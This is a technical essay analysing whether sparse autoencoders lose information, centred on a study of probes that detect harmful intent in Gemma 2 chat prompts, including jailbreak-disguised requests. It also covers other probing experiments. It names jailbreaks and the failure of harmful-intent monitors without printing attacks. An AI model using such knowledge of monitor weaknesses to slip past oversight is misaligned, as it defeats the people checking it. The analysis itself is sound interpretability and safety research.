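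The OOD examples used different prompts and disguises from the training data. The prompts came from AdvBench (another set of harmful requests), a benchmark that includes harmless prompts which chat models often refuse by mistake, and an internal chat dataset. The training data used four jailbreaks, and the OOD data used two others. Each dataset also had its own two ways of making a harmful request innocuous. Where the researchers had jailbreaks of different strengths, they put the weaker ones in the training data to make the OOD test harder.

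The probe on $x$ had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 OOD. The gaps between this probe and the one on $\hat{x}$ were:

| SAE | Training | Test | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Gemma Scope, fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. Its SAEs for the chat model had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, with no real conversations. The team suspected that these SAEs therefore lacked features specific to chat, so it trained them further on the model's own chat responses.

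The table of gaps doesn't state the metric, but it is probably AUROC, which the post reports for the probe on $x$. The numbers also don't fit differences in accuracy between a single pair of probes. On the 1,014 validation examples, accuracy can change only in steps of about 0.00099, so two probes could differ by 0.0010 or 0.0020 but not by 0.0018. The training gaps, from 4,046 examples, don't match possible accuracy differences either. The numbers could still be accuracy differences if they were averaged over several runs.

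If the unit is AUROC, the probe on the original Gemma Scope reconstructions $\hat{x}$ scored about 0.951 OOD, which means it put about 1 pair in 20 in the wrong order, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for the probe on $x$. The error ratio $R$ is then about 49, but it is very sensitive to rounding. The post gives the OOD score of the probe on $x$ as "0.999..", and if the true value were 0.9999, $R$ would be about 480.

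The test gap of 0.0018 is tiny by comparison. If half of the 1,014 validation prompts were harmful, ranking a single harmful prompt below every harmless one would lower AUROC by $1/507$, or about 0.002, so one such prompt could account for the whole gap. By the same reasoning, the OOD gap, measured on 3,850 examples, is equivalent to about 90 such prompts.

Smith and colleagues call the reconstruction probes "significantly worse" out of distribution in their summary but "slightly worse" in the body of the post. "Significantly" doesn't seem to refer to a statistical test, because the table has no error bars. An AUROC of 0.95 is still good, but about fifty times as many misordered pairs would matter a great deal to anyone using the probe to monitor a model.

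A rough calculation suggests that the choice of test examples can't explain the OOD gap. If half the OOD examples were harmful and all were independent, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.951 would be about 0.004, less than a tenth of the gap. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since disguised versions of one request aren't independent, but it would have to be several times larger to matter. The calculation doesn't account for how much the gap would vary between SAEs trained from different seeds.

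The benefit of fine-tuning is much less certain. Fine-tuning reduced the OOD gap by 0.009, or about a fifth, but that is only around two standard errors. The summary's claim that fine-tuning closes "about half the gap" to linear probes doesn't match these figures, so it presumably refers to probes on latents. The team also tried training SAEs from scratch on chat data, resetting some latents before fine-tuning, and adding the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning data. None of these made a clear difference to probing, and the team suggests the set-up may be very noisy.

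### Two cues for one concept

One possible reason the gap appears almost entirely on OOD data is that the model represents harmful intent redundantly, through several cues, and the SAE keeps only cues that happen to work on the probe's training data. Smith and colleagues didn't test this conjecture, although one of the explanations they list is that the SAE lacks some of the relevant directions.

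Suppose the activation contains two cues in orthogonal directions, cue A for alarming vocabulary and cue B for what the user wants done. Each is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and in the training data both always match the label. A regularised probe on $x$ gives them equal weight because two weights of 1 incur a smaller penalty ($1^2 + 1^2 = 2$) than one weight of 2 ($2^2 = 4$). Its score is proportional to $A + B$.

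In the OOD data, B still always matches the label, but A is wrong for a fraction $q$ of the examples in each class. Some harmful requests avoid alarming words and some harmless ones contain them. The probe on $x$ usually gives a harmful prompt a score of 2 and a harmless one a score of 0. Either scores 1 if A is wrong. A harmful and a harmless prompt tie only if A is wrong for both, which has probability $q^2$. Since ties count half,

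$$\text{AUROC}(x) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}q^2$$

Now suppose the SAE keeps A and drops B. The probe on $\hat{x}$ can use only A. It orders a pair correctly if A is right for both prompts, and the prompts tie if A is wrong for just one of them:

$$\text{AUROC}(\hat{x}) = (1-q)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2q(1-q) = 1 - q$$

With $q = 0.05$, the results are:

| Probe | AUROC, training data | AUROC, OOD data |
|---|---|---|
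| On $x$ (both cues) | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| On $\hat{x}$, SAE keeps only A | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| On $\hat{x}$, SAE keeps only B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Losing B makes no difference on the training data but produces an OOD gap of 0.049, close to the 0.048 for Gemma Scope. The mechanism could therefore produce the observed numbers, but the match is weak evidence that it did, because $q$ can be set to whatever value fits best and other simple models would fit too.

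If the SAE instead drops A, the probe on $\hat{x}$ does slightly better out of distribution than the probe on $x$, since it can no longer rely on the misleading cue. In both cases the two probes do equally well on the training data, so a researcher who tested only on similar data couldn't tell whether the SAE had lost the reliable cue, the unreliable one or neither.

One reason to expect SAEs to keep cues like A is that vocabulary varies a lot in ordinary text, so representing it reduces squared error, while a cue about what a user wants from a chatbot may vary little there. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) offers some support for the general idea. It derives conditions under which a trained SAE can leave a feature in its reconstruction error, then checks them on data unlike the SAE's training text. The clearest violations came from latents that responded to formatting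 or byte-level information in web text but to whitespace in computer code. The SAE had left out structure that would have been worth representing if it had been trained on code.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports a similar result for Gemma 2 9B. On clinical text, linear functions of the activation predicted the errors of the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs better than those of SAEs trained on clinical text. In the paper's interpretation, the general-purpose SAEs left out linear structure they could have represented. But a simple version of this explanation doesn't fit the harmful-intent study very well. If the SAEs in that study had failed only because they had never been trained on the right kind of text, adding the probe's prompts to the fine-tuning data should have helped more than it did.

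The SAE might also shrink B without removing it. In the theoretical model of *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the more features share a dimension, the more an SAE shrinks their recovered values, and some features vanish. A regularised probe would give a shrunken B little weight as long as A worked on the training data. If the activations were also somewhat noisy, the OOD result would be nearly the same as if the SAE had removed B.

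Another possible explanation, which doesn't require any cue to disappear, is that the SAE reconstructs prompts from some sources in the OOD set worse than prompts from others. If its error lowered the scores of all the AdvBench prompts and raised the scores of harmless prompts from another source, many pairs of these prompts would swap order, even if the ranking within each source stayed the same.

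Retraining the probe on half of the OOD reconstructions and testing it on the other half would help distinguish between these explanations. If B is missing from $\hat{x}$, AUROC should stay near 0.95. A large improvement would mean that $\hat{x}$ still separates the classes, and the first probe had either learned the wrong cue or was affected by a shift between sources.

### Sentiment in Pythia

A 2023 blog post, *Classifying representations of sparse autoencoders (SAEs)*, reports an early comparison in which probes did worse on SAE latents than on the model's own activations, even when the test data was the same kind as the training data. It used two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and short film reviews from IMDB. Each review went into a template that asked whether it was positive or negative and ended with "The review is". The author trained logistic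 regressions to predict the answer from the activation at the last token, and others to predict it from the SAE's latents at the same position.

The probes on latents did consistently worse than those on $x$. The post doesn't report a probe on $\hat{x}$, because its author computed the reconstructions only as a check. The author was surprised by how poor they were. The cosine similarity between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ (1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles) was between 0.92 and 0.94 in the smaller model, but fell to 0.80 at layer 10 of the larger one. At 0.80, even the best rescaling of $\hat{x}$ would leave a squared error of $1 - 0.80^2$, or about 36%, of the squared length of $x$.

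A commenter who reran the code found that the probes on latents from early layers also had low accuracy on their own training data. This was surprising, since a probe with so many inputs should have been able to memorise only about 1,000 examples. The probes failed to do so because very few latents were ever active. In the layer-2 SAE, the same two latents fired on every example and all the others stayed at zero, so the probe had only two useful inputs.

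A reconstruction probe could not have done better at that layer, because any linear probe on $\hat{x}$ is also a linear probe on those two latents. So this failure is quite different from the one in Gemma 2, where the reconstruction probe fitted its training data almost perfectly and got worse only when the data changed.

The template may have made the problem worse. All the activations came from the same final words in the same sentence, so much of each activation was probably common to every review. An SAE with very few active latents would reduce its error most by representing that common part, which carries no information about sentiment. The commenter made a related point, that the SAE's two directions had been learned to reconstruct general text, and this dataset was not representative of general text. In the last layers, hundreds of latents were active across the dataset. The commenter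 thought this would usually preserve enough of the activation to recover sentiment, even if no latent specifically represented sentiment.

The result is evidence about those early SAEs more than about SAEs in general. But it suggests counting how many latents ever fire on a labelled dataset before interpreting a low probe score, because an average L0 measured on general text wouldn't show that only two latents fire on this dataset.

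### AI-written text in GPT-2

*Initial Experiments Using SAEs to Help Detect AI Generated Text* reports a reconstruction gap of only 0.003 for GPT-2 on scientific abstracts. The 2,000 held-out abstracts came from the same collection as the training data, and the same model wrote all the AI-generated ones. The appropriate comparison is therefore the harmful-intent study's test gap (0.0018), not its out-of-distribution gap.

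The post has no error bars, but the uncertainty can be roughly estimated from the accuracies. The probe on $\hat{x}$ got 12 more abstracts wrong than the probe on $x$ (164 against 152). The standard error of this difference is roughly the square root of the number of abstracts that exactly one of the two probes got right. If there were 100 of these, the standard error would be 10, and a difference of 12 could easily be due to chance. The probe on $x$ was also more accurate in an earlier test on 750 other abstracts (91.9% against 90.8%), so using $\hat{x}$ probably lowers accuracy slightly.

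The advantage of the latents over $x$ is better supported. The probe on the latents made 112 errors, 40 fewer than the probe on $x$. The two probes disagreed on at most $152 + 112 = 264$ abstracts, so the standard error of the difference is at most about 16, and the advantage is at least about 2.5 standard errors. This doesn't account for variation between SAEs.

The author points out that telling GPT-3.5's writing from a person's was outside the training distribution of both GPT-2 and its SAEs. The data was unfamiliar to the SAE but not to the probe, and the gap stayed small. In the harmful-intent study, the OOD prompts were unfamiliar to the probe, and the gap was large. The two-cue explanation predicts this difference, because it attributes the OOD gap to a cue that stops matching the label. But the two experiments also differ in model, task and SAE, so they can't show that this explanation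 is correct.

### Memorised documents and the reconstruction error

If an SAE drops part of a signal, that part should be in the reconstruction error $e$, where another probe might detect it. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) applies this idea to membership inference, the task of working out whether a particular document was in a model's training data (here, its fine-tuning data). The researchers split each activation into $\hat{x}$ and $e$ and trained a separate detector on each part.

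In experiments on Pythia models, detectors on $\hat{x}$ performed worse than detectors on the full activation, and detectors on $e$ recovered much of the lost signal. Detectors on $e$ also outperformed detectors on $\hat{x}$ in all ten tested combinations of model and SAE, which covered six architecture families.

A detector might succeed here without finding any trace of memorisation, because the documents used for fine-tuning might be longer, use different words or produce activation vectors of a different length. The researchers found that none of document length, vector length or word counts (a "bag of words", which ignores word order) could account for the pattern. They also ran a permutation test, which shuffles the labels at random before training. A detector trained on shuffled labels should do no better than chance on new documents, and if it does, the procedure is flawed. This test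 didn't explain the pattern either.

A low score on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ alone could mean that the detector was badly trained. Finding the signal in the error $e$, as this experiment did, makes it much more likely that the SAE left it out. Methods that remove private or unsafe information by editing latents would not remove the part in $e$.

The signal can still be present in $\hat{x}$ when a probe scores higher on $e$. In the shrinkage example with added noise, where the SAE returned only 0.4 of the concept component, AUROC on $\hat{x}$ was 0.92. The error contains the other 0.6 and the same noise with the opposite sign, so a probe along this direction would have an AUROC of about 0.98 on $e$. The score on $e$ is higher only because the SAE left out more than half of the concept component.

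How surprising the result is depends partly on when the SAEs were trained. An SAE trained before the fine-tuning could not have learned what the fine-tuning added, and much of it would probably end up in the reconstruction error. Even an SAE trained afterwards might fail to capture it, because a trace left by one document appears too rarely to justify using a latent for it.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that the nonlinear part of the error contains fewer features that the SAE has yet to learn. If traces of memorised documents behave like other missing features, the detectors should rely mostly on the part that is a linear function of $x$. Training one detector on each part would test this.

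### Images, proteins and movement sensors

Outside language models, researchers have mostly reported small losses, often by passing $\hat{x}$ to something already trained on $x$. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same vector space. They trained a linear probe to classify ImageNet photographs from CLIP's image embeddings, then applied it unchanged to the SAE's reconstructions. Their accuracy figure is the share of images for which the probe made the same prediction from $\hat{x}$ as from $x$:

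| SAE | Variance left unexplained | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 64$ | 17.2% | 93.0% |
| TopK, $k = 256$ | 1.1% | 98.7% |
| Matryoshka, more weight on sparse reconstructions | 0.7% | 98.7% |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| ReLU, stronger penalty | 0.4% | 99.4% |
| ReLU, weaker penalty | 0.2% | 99.5% |

Agreement is the share of predictions that stayed the same, whether or not they match the true labels. With the first SAE, 7% of the predictions changed, so accuracy could have fallen by at most 7 percentage points. It probably fell by less, because some of the changed predictions were already wrong and a few may have become right.

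The near-perfect rows come from SAEs that are barely sparse. These SAEs had eight times as many latents as the embedding had entries. In the Matryoshka SAE with equal weights, about 25% of the latents were active on an average image, which is twice the number of entries in the embedding. The ReLU SAEs had about three to four times as many active latents as the embedding had entries. It would be surprising if an SAE with that many active latents lost much information. The TopK SAE with 64 active latents is much closer to the SAEs people use on language models, and its reconstructions changed about one prediction in fourteen.

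*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) hints at where such losses occur. The researchers trained an ImageNet classifier on the SAE's encoder output, with and without the activation function $\sigma$. Removing $\sigma$ improved accuracy for the sparsest SAEs. Without it, the encoder is linear and, with more outputs than $x$ has entries, usually preserves everything in $x$. The loss in these SAEs therefore probably came from setting values to zero, not from a poor choice of encoder directions.

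Probes on latents can also do well on images with $\sigma$ in place. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) used linear probes to distinguish 100 kinds of image. Accuracy was above 90% for every SAE trained on the vision-language model BLIP and in 18 of 19 cases for the vision model DINOv3, but lower for CLIP. These probes used $z$, so they don't measure the reconstruction gap.

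The protein experiment replaces the linear probe with a much more complicated frozen network. ESM2 is a language model trained on protein sequences, and ESMFold uses its activations to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that ESMFold's predictions differed from the correct structures by an average of 15.1 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) with all of ESM2's activations removed. The average error was 2.9 Å when ESMFold received only layer 36's activations, and 3.2 Å when it received the SAE's reconstruction of that layer instead.

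The errors to compare are 3.2 and 2.9 Å, since both use layer 36 alone. The test covered 17 proteins, chosen partly because ESMFold could predict them well, and the errors varied between proteins with a standard deviation of 2.1 to 2.6 Å. Each average therefore has a standard error of about 0.6 Å, twice the difference between them. Comparing the two errors protein by protein would give a more precise estimate of the difference. The result shows that the SAE kept most of what ESMFold needs for these proteins, but it doesn't rule out a small loss.

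*FoGConcept* (2026) reports an even closer reconstruction in a model that uses movement sensors to detect freezing of gait, a symptom of Parkinson's disease in which a person suddenly can't step forward. An SAE with 2,048 latents, 32 of them active at a time, explained 99.76% of the variance, and the frozen detector kept nearly all of its task-relevant information. Reducing the SAE to 512 latents lowered explained variance only to 99.73%, and just 245 of them were ever active. The activations may therefore be much simpler than a language model's. The model also has only one task, so the information needed for it probably accounts for a large share of the variance, and an SAE trained to minimise squared error would tend to keep it. A chat model represents many things besides harmful intent, so the same training would do much less to preserve information about it.

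## Does a lower probe score show that a feature was lost?

Smith and colleagues took their reconstruction gap as a sign that the SAE discards information relevant to harmful intent. It is tempting to go further and say that the SAE lost one of the model's features. That argument runs as follows:

1. A probe can read the concept from $x$.
2. An equally well-fitted probe reads it less well from $\hat{x}$.
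3. What the probe reads in $x$ is a feature of the model.
4. Therefore, the SAE lost a feature.

Each of the first three claims can be false. Even if all three are true, the lost feature may not be the one the label describes.

### Memorisation and control tasks

A probe can score well on $x$ by memorising, even if the model doesn't represent the concept. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. If the activation encodes which word it is, the probe can memorise each word's usual tag.

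Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn this way. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn from the 45 real tags, and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with language, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. For the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, the results were:

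| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags but differ greatly in how much they can memorise.

Comparing a probe on $x$ with a probe on $\hat{x}$ removes part of this problem. If memorising helps both probes equally, it cancels in the reconstruction gap. But one kind of vector may be easier to memorise from than the other, as Hewitt and Liang found when they compared two layers of ELMo. The linear probe scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second with the real tags, and 71.2% and 65.2% with the random tags. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second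 layer, so the probe there relies on it less. The lower score on the real tags therefore need not mean that the second layer represents parts of speech worse. Similarly, an SAE that made rare words harder to identify could lower a probe's score without losing any information about grammar.

A researcher can check for this by measuring the gap on a control task as well:

$$G - G_{\text{control}} = \text{selectivity}(x) - \text{selectivity}(\hat{x})$$

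If we treat the two ELMo layers as $x$ and $\hat{x}$, $G$ is 0.6 points and $G_{\text{control}}$ is 6.0, so a gap as small as 0.6 could come from memorisation. The difference of $-5.4$ is not a corrected gap, because a probe that memorises less well doesn't lose the same number of points on both tasks.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because their random tags ignore context. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags comes only from the probe. Its prompt-based probe got 74% on them, which made it look like the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. This second objection matters less for the reconstruction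 gap, because the control tests whether $x$ and $\hat{x}$ differ in how much they help a probe to memorise.

Datasets of whole prompts need a different control, since each prompt usually appears only once. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a control that could be adapted. Its probes predict whether an activation taken from a model's written-out reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers trained probes on the real labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. In the harmful-intent data, a researcher could similarly shuffle labels among the HarmBench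 prompts, some of which had become harmless after rewording. A control probe could then learn that HarmBench prompts are usually harmful, but not which ones are.

### Confounds in the reconstruction error

A control with random labels doesn't reveal a confound, which is another property of the dataset that happens to match the label. In Smith and colleagues' early dataset, only harmless prompts contained questions. A probe that detected question marks could have had high selectivity, doing well on the real labels and badly on random ones, without learning anything about harm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property, but a confound like this one could also produce it.

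The reconstruction gap cancels a confound only if the SAE keeps it. Suppose 90% of harmless prompts and 10% of harmful ones contain a question mark, and the activation has no other information about the label. A probe on $x$ then has an AUROC of

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1) = 0.90$$

If the SAE drops the information about question marks, AUROC on $\hat{x}$ is 0.5. This is 0.40 lower than on the model's own activations, although the SAE has lost no information about harm. Computing AUROC separately for prompts with and without question marks shows that the probe on the model's own activations relied on question marks, because both probes then score 0.5 in each group.

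To do this, a researcher has to know what the confound is. Smith and colleagues found theirs by inspecting the latents whose average values differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. That won't work for a confound in $e$, because no latent represents it. Smith and colleagues note that Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems by running a linear probe over ordinary text and reading the highest-scoring passages. Ranking the passages by $w \cdot e$, the amount by which reconstruction changes the probe's score, would adapt this method to confounds that the SAE has dropped.

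### Sample size, regularisation and nonlinear information

The two probes may have identical settings and still not be equally well fitted, because one kind of vector may require more training examples. Suppose the concept adds exactly $a$ to one entry of an activation, and another 1,000 entries contain independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The SAE reduces $a$ from 1 to 0.4 and changes nothing else. A simple probe uses the difference between the two class averages as its weights. With $n$ training examples, half of them positive, its AUROC is approximately

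$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a^2\sqrt{n}}{2\sqrt{2}\cdot 0.5^2\cdot\sqrt{1000}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives:

| Training examples | AUROC on $x$ | AUROC on $\hat{x}$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.998 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| 40,000 | 1.000 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 400,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.00 |

The concept can be read perfectly from both vectors, but the probe on $\hat{x}$ needs about 39 times as many examples ($1/0.4^4$) to do equally well. A better method of fitting the probe would need fewer, because it would learn to ignore the noisy entries. A learning curve plots the gap between the two probes' scores against the number of training examples. If the gap keeps shrinking, the concept is harder to learn from $\hat{x}$ but hasn't disappeared.

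*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures the effort of learning by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. One way to compute this is to train the probe on growing portions of the data and add up its loss on each next portion, so a probe that learns slowly gets a higher total. The paper reports that the results depend less on tuning than those from accuracy and control tasks do.

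Tuning makes a large difference in Hewitt and Liang's results. Limiting the size of the hidden layer improved selectivity with little loss of accuracy, whereas dropout, the most popular regularisation for probes at the time, often did not. Training on fewer sentences made the part-of-speech probes more selective, apparently because grammatical rules take fewer examples to learn than a list of random tags. The same restriction greatly reduced accuracy on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. So no single sample size or penalty makes every comparison fair, and a researcher should check whether the gap persists across a range of both.

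A gap that persists with plenty of data may still be limited to linear probes. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* distinguishes linear representation, where activations are linear mixtures of concepts, from linear accessibility, where a linear function can recover the concepts. With $N$ possible concepts and $k$ active at once, approximate linear recovery needs a number of dimensions that grows at least as fast as

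$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{N}{k}$$

Nonlinear methods can recover $k$ active concepts out of $N$ from about $k \log(N/k)$ dimensions. Ignoring constants, linear methods need $k/\log k$ times as many, or about 13 times as many when 50 concepts are active. A vector can therefore contain a concept that a linear probe reads poorly because other concepts interfere.

The obvious check is to train a small neural network as a probe on both $x$ and $\hat{x}$. On Hewitt and Liang's grammatical dependency task, adding a hidden layer to a simpler probe raised accuracy from 89.0% to 92.3%, so some of the information seemed to require a nonlinear probe. But accuracy on the random control also rose, from 82.4% to 93.0%, so a nonlinear probe's score needs to be compared with a control score. If the nonlinear probe closes the gap between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, then $\hat{x}$ still contains the information,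 but in a form that can't be read from a single direction. If the gap remains, the information is more likely to have been lost, though a different probe or more data might still recover the concept.

### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

Even a perfect comparison of probes shows only what a classifier can decode from the activations, and the model may not use that information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations and measuring how the model's predictions changed.

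They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from the surrounding text. To remove a property, they trained a linear classifier for it and projected the activations so that the directions the classifier used became zero. They then trained another classifier on what remained and repeated the process until a new one could do no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. These are some of the results from BERT's last layer:

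| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction, normal | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

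A probe could detect the start of a phrase much better than chance, yet removing this information didn't hurt word prediction. If an SAE dropped it, the probe would score much lower on the reconstruction than on the original activations, even though the model doesn't need the information at that layer. By contrast, removing part-of-speech information hurt prediction far more than removing random directions.

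Elazar and colleagues have weaker evidence for their conclusion that grammatical relations are also important for prediction. Removing them required removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. As another check, they gave the model the true labels for the removed property and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the procedure had probably removed other useful information as well.

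Whether a model uses a property can also depend on the input. The results above are for words that BERT could see. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. This small difference suggests that "unused" was too strong a description, even for the same layer of the same model.

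Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with a property's importance (0.085), but a sample that small could have revealed only a very strong relationship. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that a high probe score doesn't mean the model uses the property.

### Rival explanations for the harmful-intent result

Smith and colleagues listed several reasons why SAE probes might do worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent. They were mainly trying to explain why probes on a few latents failed, but the reconstruction gap helps to distinguish between these reasons.

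One possible explanation is that harmful intent isn't a simple function of a few features that the model uses. A sparse probe, which can use only a few latents, would then do poorly even on a perfect SAE. But this can't explain the reconstruction gap by itself, because a probe on $\hat{x}$ can combine any number of features. If the SAE had captured them all accurately, $\hat{x}$ would be nearly the same as $x$ and the gap would be close to zero.

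The SAE may also have learned the relevant features badly. Splitting one feature between several latents needn't remove any information from $\hat{x}$, but a latent that often fails to fire does, which can produce a gap. Missing directions, the explanation most often drawn from a reconstruction gap, would produce one directly. Smith and colleagues also considered that the latents might represent misleading patterns as well as reliable ones, so a sparse probe would be no more likely to use the reliable ones. They guessed that a mixture of these explanations was correct. The gap of about 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar prompts suggests that missing or badly learned features are part of the explanation, provided the gap didn't come from a confound or a badly fitted probe.

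The explanations can also combine, so that the SAE loses features but "the SAE lost harmful intent" is still false. Suppose the model has no separate feature for harmful intent, and the probe adds up 100 independent features, such as mentions of weapons or requests for secrecy. If each is 0.4 standard deviations higher on average in harmful prompts, AUROC is 0.998. If the SAE drops 40 of them, AUROC falls to 0.986, even though there was no harmful-intent feature to lose.

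A probe may even fail because the SAE dropped something unrelated to the concept. Let $c$ be 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones, and let $n$ be random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The activation is

$$x = (c+n,\; n)$$

The probe $w = (1, -1)$ subtracts the second entry from the first, which cancels the noise and separates the classes perfectly. If the SAE keeps only the first entry, $\hat{x} = (c+n,\, 0)$ and AUROC falls to 0.76. The SAE has kept the concept but lost the entry that the probe used to cancel the noise.

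Comparing the average reconstruction errors of the two classes can distinguish these cases. Here $e = (0, n)$, which has the same average for positive and negative examples. If the SAE had dropped the concept, the error would be $(c, 0)$ and the averages would differ by 1 in the first entry. This test is easy to run once you have $x$ and $\hat{x}$. It would miss a loss whose errors cancel in the average, for example if the SAE overstates the concept on some prompts and understates it on others.

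### Putting part of the error back into the model

An intervention can test whether the model uses what the probe lost. Suppose a chat model refuses most harmful requests, and that it refuses fewer of them when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$ at one layer. This alone doesn't link refusal to the probe, because $\hat{x}$ differs from $x$ in many ways. The researcher can then restore only the part of the error along the probe's direction:

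$$x' = \hat{x} + \frac{w\cdot e}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Taking the dot product with $w$ gives $w\cdot x' = w\cdot\hat{x} + w\cdot e = w\cdot x$, so the original probe gives exactly its original scores. If $B$ is the refusal rate, the share of the lost behaviour that returns is

$$\frac{B(x') - B(\hat{x})}{B(x) - B(\hat{x})}$$

For example, if the model refuses 90% of harmful requests normally, 60% with $\hat{x}$ and 84% with $x'$, the share is 0.8. A high share would be good evidence that the model uses the restored information, as long as restoring an equal amount of error along other directions has little effect. It is also useful to do the reverse and remove only this part of the error from $x$, because that test doesn't depend on whether the model tolerates the SAE's other errors.

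A low share is harder to interpret because the model may use a different direction from the probe. In the two-entry example, the intervention turns $\hat{x} = (c+n,\, 0)$ into $(c + n/2,\; n/2)$. The probe works perfectly again, but neither entry has its original value. The experiment is therefore worth repeating along the direction in which the average errors of the two classes differ. The model might also be able to produce the same behaviour in other ways, in which case it could keep refusing whatever happens to this direction.

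### Reconstructions on a task with known features

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) studies indirect object identification, a task for which earlier experiments had already shown what information the model uses. GPT-2 Small reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". The earlier experiments had traced the attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that solve this task. These heads rely on three attributes: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first.

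The researchers built a supervised dictionary from these attributes. For example, the vector for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where the answer is Mary minus the average over all sentences. Adding the three relevant vectors to the overall average $\bar{x}$ gives a reconstruction that contains only the known attributes. If this reconstruction works well, an SAE's reconstruction could in principle work equally well.

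They scored reconstructions by the model's preference for the correct name, which is its log-probability for that name minus its log-probability for the other one. Let $D(v)$ be the average preference when $v$ replaces the activation. $D(x)$ was about 3.3. The two scores are

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{D(\hat{x})}{D(x)}, \qquad \text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{|D(\bar{x}+e) - D(\bar{x})|}{|D(x) - D(\bar{x})|}$$

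Sufficiency is high if the model can still do the task with the reconstruction, and necessity is high if it can't do the task with the average activation $\bar{x}$ plus the reconstruction error $e$. Suppose $D(\bar{x})$ is 0.3 and $D(\bar{x}+e)$ is 1.3. Adding the error then restores 1.0 of the 3.0 in lost preference, so necessity is $1 - 1.0/3.0$, or 0.67. Measuring necessity is a causal version of training a probe on $e$.

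The supervised dictionary and ReLU SAEs trained only on sentences from this task did well on both scores, but ReLU SAEs trained on general web text did not. The web-text SAEs' poor scores are stronger evidence of lost features than a reconstruction gap is, because the attributes came from causal experiments on the model and the scores measure the model's own behaviour.

Makelov and colleagues suggest that the web-text SAEs did worse because their training data was a poor match for the task. In the harmful-intent study, adding the probe's prompts to the SAE's training data didn't clearly help, possibly because the features in those prompts had to compete with others for latents. An SAE trained only on one kind of sentence can use its whole dictionary for that task, while a fine-tuned chat SAE still has to reconstruct everything else. Makelov and colleagues' sentences also follow fixed templates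 with three known attributes, and nobody has a comparable list of attributes for harmful intent.

SAEs that reconstructed activations well didn't always have useful latents. When the researchers tried to change one attribute by removing one latent and adding another, the ReLU SAEs trained on the task did much worse than the supervised dictionary, but TopK SAEs did almost as well as it did.

### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

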